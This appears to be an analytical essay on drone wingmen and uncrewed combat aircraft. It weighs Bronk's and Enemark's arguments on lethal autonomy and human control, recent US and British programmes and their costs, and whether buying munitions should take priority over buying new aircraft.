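Bronk argues that armed forces already own weapons that choose their own targets, including anti-ship missiles, advanced cruise missiles and loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find something to attack. Commanders have a legal duty to use such weapons only in ways that suit the situation, and Bronk thinks the same rule could cover UCAVs. In a war like the one in Ukraine, he wrote, a UCAV could safely fire back at any hostile fighter or fire-control radar that locked on to it, because civilians would have neither.

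This argument is persuasive for radars, and Israel's Harpy already hunts them in much this way. But knowing that a target is military doesn't settle whether attacking it is lawful. As Bronk explained in 2018, the law also requires the expected harm to civilians to be proportionate to the military advantage, which is a subjective judgement. A radar's signal isn't enough to make that judgement, because it doesn't show whether civilians live nearby.

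The UCAV could also hit friendly forces, because a NATO battery that mistook it for an enemy would lock on to it too. Enemark mentions past cases in which the American Patriot air defence system misidentified friendly aircraft as enemies and its operators failed to overrule it.

An anti-ship missile usually picks its target within minutes of a human firing it towards a known group of ships, whereas a UCAV might search a large area of land for hours and attack several times. The commander would therefore be responsible for many more possible mistakes. Limits on where the aircraft can fly, for how long and what it can attack would reduce that number, but would also make the aircraft less useful.

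In 2018 Bronk noted that Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member countries to review new weapons, and that many people read this as demanding "meaningful human control". A UCAV with a working link could meet that standard, but its ability to kill without a link would be controversial. He therefore wanted European governments to debate the issue openly and early. He also expected the public to accept more autonomy in a war for national survival than in a distant war of choice.

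Enemark objects that a person can be present without being in control. To be in control, a pilot needs enough time to check a target and stop a mistaken attack. American plans have envisaged up to five drones per fighter. Pilots of most existing American fighters would direct them from a tablet, according to European Security & Defence. If the software produces a list of targets while the pilot is avoiding missiles, the pilot could easily miss a wrongly labelled airliner. People also tend to trust automated systems too much, especially when they have more information than they can handle. Enemark reports that a director of Boeing's wingman programme has acknowledged the risk of overload.

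Bronk rejects the idea of connecting the pilot's brain directly to a computer to speed up decisions, because it would weaken the pilot's moral agency and could expose a captured pilot to harm.

The objection applies to Bronk's UCAV, since no one can stop an attack once the link is lost. But it weakens the wingman designers' reply at least as much, because that reply depends on the pilot being a real check. A commander who spends an hour on the ground deciding where a UCAV may fly and what it may attack could have more control over the outcome than a pilot who has three seconds to approve a target. Enemark would probably not accept this, because he thinks control during combat requires decisions during combat. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and British policy for "context-appropriate human involvement", and either phrase could allow both arrangements.

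Politics may be a bigger obstacle than law. At the 2021 conference, Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations called lethal autonomy a major political problem for Germany, which could not then agree even to arm remotely piloted drones. Yet Germany led Airbus's part of the Franco-German-Spanish fighter programme, and that part included the larger uncrewed aircraft. Gros wanted these to be able to finish missions without a link. The German debate has shifted since, and by 2026 Bergs was writing about CCAs for the Luftwaffe. But buying the aircraft doesn't settle what they may do without a link, and allies who disagree about that would find it hard to share one design.

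Bronk concedes that highly automated UCAVs may be technically and politically unsuitable for peacetime interceptions. Fighters on alert regularly intercept aircraft that stray into national airspace or stop answering the radio, and a mistake could bring down an airliner. Britain would therefore still need a crewed fighter to take over from the Typhoon, perhaps more F-35s. This makes his UCAV an addition to a fighter fleet, although he presented it as an alternative to a fighter programme.

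### What the flight tests show

American tests in 2025 and 2026 made progress, mostly on skills a wingman needs when its link is working. Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A, the two aircraft in the first CCA batch, both flew beside crewed fighters in the summer of 2026. D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that the fighter pilots did not control them. These flights are relevant to Bronk's worry about mixed teams because they show that the aircraft can keep formation with a human, though a much better test would be doing so while the human is dodging missiles.

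Tests of drones taking orders from a cockpit have gone further. *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* (Hodges, 2025) describes an exercise in Florida in which the pilots of an F-16 and an F-15E each controlled two Valkyrie drones in an air combat scenario. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave high-level orders to one YFQ-44A, and the drone's software worked out the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks. The pilot didn't have to fly the drone, which supports the designers' claim that a wingman needs only occasional instructions. But each pilot in these tests controlled only one or two drones, so the results are limited evidence about the pilot with five that Enemark describes.

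By July 2026 a YFQ-44A had also launched an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, and the US Air Force's chief of staff said it had locked on to and tracked a target, according to TechNews' *進度扳回一城，Anduril YFQ-44A 成功實彈試射 AIM-120* (2026). In November a YFQ-42A fired one from an internal bay at a digital target, according to Stassis's *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (2026).

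A launch on a range tests whether the missile leaves the aircraft safely and receives the right data. It provides little evidence of whether software can pick the right target in a confused battle. Rogoway (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* that the Air Force used earlier flights with unarmed weapons to check that the aircraft carried out its operators' commands precisely. An air force should want that from a wingman, but Bronk's UCAV also has to behave well when it receives no commands. The U.S. Air Force describes its contractors' autonomy flights as "semi-autonomous" in *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*.

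Testing the aircraft under jamming would do most to settle the argument, and the flights above don't show whether they can fight in those conditions. A convincing trial would cut the link without warning, block satellite navigation, and require the aircraft to find a mobile launcher among decoys and friendly radars. An air force that had run such a trial would have good reason to keep the results secret, because they would help an enemy design better jammers.

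## Delivery dates, and whether missiles should come first

A wingman that passed such a trial would still be useless until squadrons had it in large numbers. The RAF has promised this several times since 2021 and has usually missed its dates, while the American programme has recently met some of its own ahead of schedule.

### Britain's promises

When Air Marshal Turner spoke in March 2021 of a combat force up to 80 per cent uncrewed by 2040, he was echoing Air Chief Marshal Sir Mike Wigston, then head of the RAF. Earlier that year Wigston had given a lecture in the character of his own successor in 2040, who, according to Forces News' *Future RAF*, looked back on a force "more than 80% uncrewed or remotely crewed".

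The figure is easier to reach than it sounds, because Wigston counted small swarming drones and the remotely piloted Protector as well as wingmen. An air force with 100 crewed fighters would need 400 uncrewed aircraft to reach 80 per cent. Buying 400 wingmen at $25 million each would cost $10 billion, but 400 small drones would cost a tiny fraction of that.

Even the small drones came late. In *The Chief of the Air Staff's speech*, given in July 2021, Wigston said that 216 Squadron had proved the value of swarms in trials with more than 20 drones working together. He aimed to declare them operational in little over a year, with more than one squadron. Yet The Aviationist's *UK Reveals StormShroud Electronic Warfare Drone* (2025) reports that as of 2024 the squadron hadn't completed any drone testing or evaluation. These accounts are hard to reconcile, unless government scientists and contractors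 did most of the work in the early trials.

Mosquito was supposed to provide the wingmen. Spirit AeroSystems won the contract for the £30 million demonstrator in 2021, and it was due to fly by the end of 2023, according to Breaking Defense's *The UK killed its Project Mosquito drone program*. The RAF cancelled it on 24 June 2022, according to the date on the press release reprinted in Joint Forces' *RAF Capabilities Office Halts Project MOSQUITO* (2022). Accounts that date the cancellation to 2023 have probably confused it with the planned first flight.

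The official explanation, in *Royal Air Force Rapid Capabilities Office announce review of Project Mosquito*, was that smaller and cheaper aircraft looked like better value. Newdick (2026), in *UK Unveils Storm Fighter Loyal Wingman Program*, suspects that the budget was too small. Both explanations could be true. Mosquito's budget was less than a sixth of what Britain spent on Taranis, which never had to become a cheap product.

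The first result of the new approach was StormShroud, a version of the AR3, the jamming drone mentioned earlier. The RAF declared it in service on 2 May 2025, but its first in-service flight came a month later, and the RAF's *StormShroud Takes Flight* reports that in 2026 work on its advanced autonomy had only begun. In June 2026, the government's *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces* still promised to bring it into service "this year". "In service" in 2025 seems to have meant that a squadron had the drone and could start learning to use it.

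StormShroud isn't a wingman either. It cruises at 46 knots, so it can't fly beside a Typhoon and would take more than two hours to cover 100 nautical miles.

Britain's wingman programme, Storm Fighter, dates from July 2026. When ministers named it on 16 July, Newdick could find no formal design, contractor or timetable, and the government's published aim was to fly a demonstrator by 2030. Six days later BAE Systems unveiled Brontanax, an aircraft about the size of a Hawk trainer. In *Defence Secretary Wes Streeting MP, keynote speech at AGF Defence Summit*, the new defence secretary promised a demonstrator flight in 2027 and an operational Storm Fighter by the end of the decade.

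The flight date moved forward three years within a month because BAE had already built the aircraft. Young (2026), in *UK's BAE enters uncrewed fighter competition with 'Brontanax'*, reports that the company has spent hundreds of millions of pounds of its own money on the project, which began in 2022. That makes the 2027 flight fairly believable. The service date is less certain. Jennings (2026), in *Farnborough 2026*, puts an operational capability in the early 2030s.

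BAE wants Brontanax to have 70 to 80 per cent of a fighter's capabilities for less than a quarter of the cost, or about $25 million. If it succeeds, Bronk's argument about capability and price will look much weaker, but no one outside the company can check the claim before the aircraft flies. Streeting wants the Storm Fighter aircraft to fly 500 miles ahead of the Typhoons controlling them, which would lose the short radio link that makes a wingman hard to jam.

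The government has set aside £300 million, about $400 million, to start the programme. That would buy 16 aircraft at BAE's target price if development were free. It's enough for a demonstrator and some design work, but an RAF that is 80 per cent uncrewed would need far more.

### Progress in America and Australia

The American programme has moved faster than a sceptic would have expected. One of the two prototypes flew less than two years after the programme's launch, according to the Air Force Test Center. General Atomics took 15 months from contract to first flight, and GovConWire (2026) reports that the production contracts of June 2026 came four months early. Those contracts went to both Anduril and General Atomics and cover engineering work as well as production. Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* reports that a competition for the autonomy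 software was still running.

The Air Force's fleet targets have been less steady. TWZ's *200 NGAD Fighters, 1,000 Advanced Drones In USAF’s Future Plans* reported that Kendall first based planning on a notional fleet of about 1,000. In April 2026 officials told Congress that they would acquire more than 150 before fiscal 2031, according to Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031*. By September the plan was at least 500 by 2032, and Trevithick reports that the service also wants 500 new drones to replace the Reaper.

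Going from 150 aircraft to 500 in about two years would mean building roughly 175 a year. The factories could probably manage that. Anduril says its line can already produce up to 150 a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Air Force awards production contracts to Anduril for drone wingmen*, and General Atomics also has a line. Funding is more doubtful, because the 2027 budget request would pay for only 30 to 40 aircraft.

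Asia Times cites two sceptics, Allen and Goldston, who expect no meaningful number of drones before September 2029. They also complain that the target price has risen from $3 million to $25–30 million. If the first figure was for a much simpler drone, the Air Force later decided it wanted a more complex one. Bronk would expect that kind of change to make a cheap aircraft expensive.

Australia's MQ-28 is also ahead of anything in Britain. In June 2026 Boeing took a test aircraft representative of the production version to Valiant Shield, an exercise in the Northern Mariana Islands. Young reports that the MQ-28 could be flying for Australia by 2028. Other countries are moving more cautiously. In April 2026 the Netherlands formalised a partnership with the US Air Force to acquire prototypes, according to Air Combat Command's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*.

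### Bronk's complaint about optimistic estimates

In his 2023 commentary for RUSI, Bronk accused the Ministry of Defence and industry of habitually using "overly optimistic cost estimates to lock in politically binding commitments". He was writing about GCAP rather than wingmen, and his main evidence was the Typhoon.

In 2011, Britain's auditors put the cost to Britain of developing, buying and upgrading Typhoon at £22.95 billion, which Bronk converted to about £34.5 billion in 2022–23 prices. Germany paid a similar amount, Italy somewhat less, and Spain about €15 billion. He therefore estimated a total of roughly £100 billion for the four countries, excluding weapons development, bases, training and the cost of flying the aircraft. The total is approximate because, to adjust for inflation, he had to assume when most of the money was spent.

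GCAP's managers said they would deliver in half the time and at half the cost of earlier programmes. Bronk pointed out that even half of Typhoon's cost would be £50 billion. If GCAP cost as much as Typhoon, a 40 per cent British share would be £40 billion. At the time, the ministry's published estimate for the whole programme up to 2070 was £10.69 billion. Bronk also thought the 2035 delivery date was optimistic.

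Events since then support him on cost. Britain has spent more than £5 billion on its wider future combat air programme since 2018 and plans to invest another £8.6 billion in GCAP over the next four years, according to *708 million to accelerate UK next generation air combat technology* (2026). The total, more than £13.6 billion by about 2030, exceeds an estimate meant to last until 2070, and the first aircraft isn't due for another five years after that. Inflation and the wider scope of the £5 billion explain part of the difference. But Bronk also complained that the government wouldn't fund the fighter properly, and it has now committed money for the full design and development phase.

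His criticism applies less well to wingmen so far. The RAF cancelled Mosquito after the design phase, before the project became too big to stop. BAE's investment in Brontanax also puts some of the early risk on shareholders. But there are signs of the habit he described. Streeting adopted Brontanax as the demonstrator within a week of Newdick's report that the RAF had yet to publish formal requirements. He also said the programme would support 2,000 jobs once a full production line was running. Britain hasn't ordered any production aircraft, and the prospect of those jobs will make it harder to decide against doing so.

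Newdick quotes an RAF official as saying that the RAF should "rip up" its CCA programme and "start again" if a wingman takes 70 per cent of an F-35's build time and costs three-quarters as much. That threshold is very generous, since an aircraft at half the price of an F-35 would pass but still be too expensive to lose often.

### Why Bronk would buy weapons first

In a 2026 commentary for RUSI, Bronk makes a different objection, which would apply even if wingmen arrived on time and at the promised price. Europe has well over a thousand modern fighters, and he thinks they are broadly good enough to fight Russia's air force and air defences. But in a war in the next few years, he expects European air forces to run out of suitable weapons long before they run out of aircraft or pilots.

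The British F-35B is his best example. It is a stealth aircraft designed to attack advanced air defences, but its only bomb, the Paveway IV, has too short a range to be useful against them. SPEAR, a small cruise missile, was meant to solve this, but it is years late and won't enter service until at least the early 2030s. Britain has therefore approved buying an American glide bomb, the GBU-53/B, which can hit moving targets from a considerable distance. Each F-35B can carry eight, so Bronk says the purchase raises the number of useful weapons it can take on each sortie against serious defences from zero to eight.

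The Typhoon has a similar problem. Its Storm Shadow cruise missile has plenty of range, but it is scarce and suits only fixed targets such as bunkers. Its other ground-attack weapons must be released too close to the defences. The RAF would also need Meteor, the Typhoon's long-range air-to-air missile, against the Russian Su-34s that drop glide bombs on troops, but stocks are limited.

Bronk argues that wingmen would not fix any of this, because they need missiles and bombs too. They could make the shortage worse if they took money from weapons for existing jets.

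The British glide-bomb order has no public price, but in 2023 Norway got approval to buy 580 of the bombs, with training and support, for up to $293 million, or about $505,000 per bomb. At that price, one $25 million CCA costs as much as 49 bombs, enough to fill an F-35B six times.

This comparison has limits. The Norwegian price is a maximum and includes support, so additional bombs should cost less. The CCA price leaves out development, and a CCA can fly again. Bronk also concedes that the GBU-53/B is slower than a powered missile and much easier to shoot down, so eight bombs may score far fewer than eight hits. The bombs also need an aircraft to carry them. If an F-35 costs $90 million and has a 5 per cent chance of being shot down on each sortie, the average loss per sortie is $4.5 million, slightly more than the $4 million worth of bombs it carries. At higher loss rates, protecting the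 aircraft matters more than the price of its weapons, and wingmen might help protect it.

Whether the bombs or the jets run out first depends on the loss rate and the size of the stockpile. Suppose an air force has 24 F-35Bs, each carrying eight bombs per sortie, and can't replace its losses. The table shows how many bombs they could use, on average, before all the jets were shot down.

| Chance of losing a jet on each sortie | Total sorties | Bombs the jets could use | Cost at the Norwegian price |
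| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1,200 | 9,600 | $4.8 billion |
| 5% | 480 | 3,840 | $1.9 billion |
| 10% | 240 | 1,920 | $970 million |
| 20% | 120 | 960 | $480 million |

A stock of 580 bombs would last for about 72 sorties, or three days if every jet flew once a day. The jets would run out before the bombs only if each had a one-in-three chance of being shot down on every sortie. No air force would keep flying with losses that high, so for a stockpile of this size Bronk is clearly right.

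The same calculation also shows where his argument stops applying. At a 10 per cent loss rate, this air force could use no more than about 2,000 bombs, and after that it should spend its next billion dollars on something else. A European air force could reach that point within a few years if it ordered weapons in earnest, at about the time wingmen are due.

### Replies to the munitions argument

Supporters of wingmen can reply that Russia will also destroy aircraft on the ground. According to Bronk's report, Gunzinger warned at the 2021 conference that Russian and Chinese missiles could threaten airbases far from their own borders and that the US Air Force faced major losses in the opening weeks of a war. If missiles destroyed half of the 24 jets before they took off, the loss rate above which the jets run out before the 580 bombs do would fall from one in three to one in six. That still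 favours buying bombs, though the missiles might hit the bomb stores too.

Most wingmen are vulnerable to the same attack because they need runways. An air force could spread them over many airfields, but it could do the same with its fighters. Asia Times describes a 2025 study in which Travis Sharp modelled a war over Taiwan with 500 dispersed CCAs. Bronk wants European air forces to spend on passive protection for existing jets, which would include hardened shelters. A shelter that saves one F-35 from a missile saves more than the price of three CCAs.

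Many of the jets would also be unavailable. At the availability rates Bronk gave in 2018, only 200 to 500 of a thousand fighters would be ready at a given time. In 2023 he blamed poor availability in the RAF on shortages of spare parts and engineers. This hardly helps the case for wingmen, which would need both too, but the shortages suggest that spare parts should be near the top of the list with missiles.

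A better reply is that a wingman can make each weapon more useful. Bronk accepts that uncrewed aircraft can carry weapons or sensors closer to the enemy for the same risk. A glide bomb can follow a moving launcher, but someone has to find the launcher first. A wingman that found it might allow a salvo to succeed that would otherwise be wasted. How much this would help depends on how often European jets would have bombs but no targets, and nobody has published that figure.

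Jamming is the clearest exception to Bronk's rule, because a jamming drone doesn't need missiles. The RAF initially invested £19 million in StormShroud, its jamming drone, according to UAS Vision's *StormShroud Marks the Future of UK Air Combat Power*. That is roughly the price of one CCA or 50 glide bombs. If a few of these drones let a strike force get its bombs past one missile battery, they could easily be worth more than 50 extra bombs that the battery would shoot down.

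Crewed jets also take more of the money Britain could spend on missiles than wingmen do. *Over 4 billion invested in next generation fighter jet* (2026) reports that the investment plan provided £300 million for wingmen, £2.2 billion for more F-35s and over £1.1 billion for Typhoon. At the Norwegian price, the wingman money would buy about 800 glide bombs and the F-35 money nearly 6,000. If Europe has enough aircraft, Bronk's argument is stronger against buying extra F-35s than against Storm Fighter. Janes reports that the plan also funds increased production of some air-launched weapons, so ministers have accepted part of his advice.

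Munitions programmes can run late too. SPEAR is so delayed that some CCAs may enter service before it does, and Britain took most of a decade after its first F-35Bs arrived to choose a stopgap. Putting missiles first is only quick if air forces buy existing weapons that their aircraft can already carry.

### A change of view or of priority

Bronk championed UCAVs from 2018 to 2023, but in his 2026 commentary he ranked both UCAVs and CCAs below munitions. This is mostly a change of priority, since someone can consistently prefer UCAVs to a new fighter and glide bombs to both. In 2023 he was comparing a small UCAV fleet with a fighter that might cost Britain £40 billion, and he already complained that the RAF had too few weapons for attacking air defences. In 2026 he was comparing new aircraft with bombs for jets that Britain already owns, in a war that might come within a few years. He still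 thinks uncrewed fleets may eventually be cheaper than crewed ones.

But he does seem to have changed his mind on one point. In 2023 his main military reason for wanting UCAVs was NATO's desperate shortage of aircraft for attacking air defences and gathering intelligence behind them. In 2026 he wrote that Europe's existing fighters were broadly sufficient both as aircraft and as sensors. He doesn't explain the difference. The shortage may have eased, because European air forces have received more F-35s since 2023 and a bomb that can follow a moving target needs less precise information at launch. If his earlier assessment is still right, Europe needs some UCAVs as well as the bombs, because its pilots may not be able to find the launchers they need to hit.
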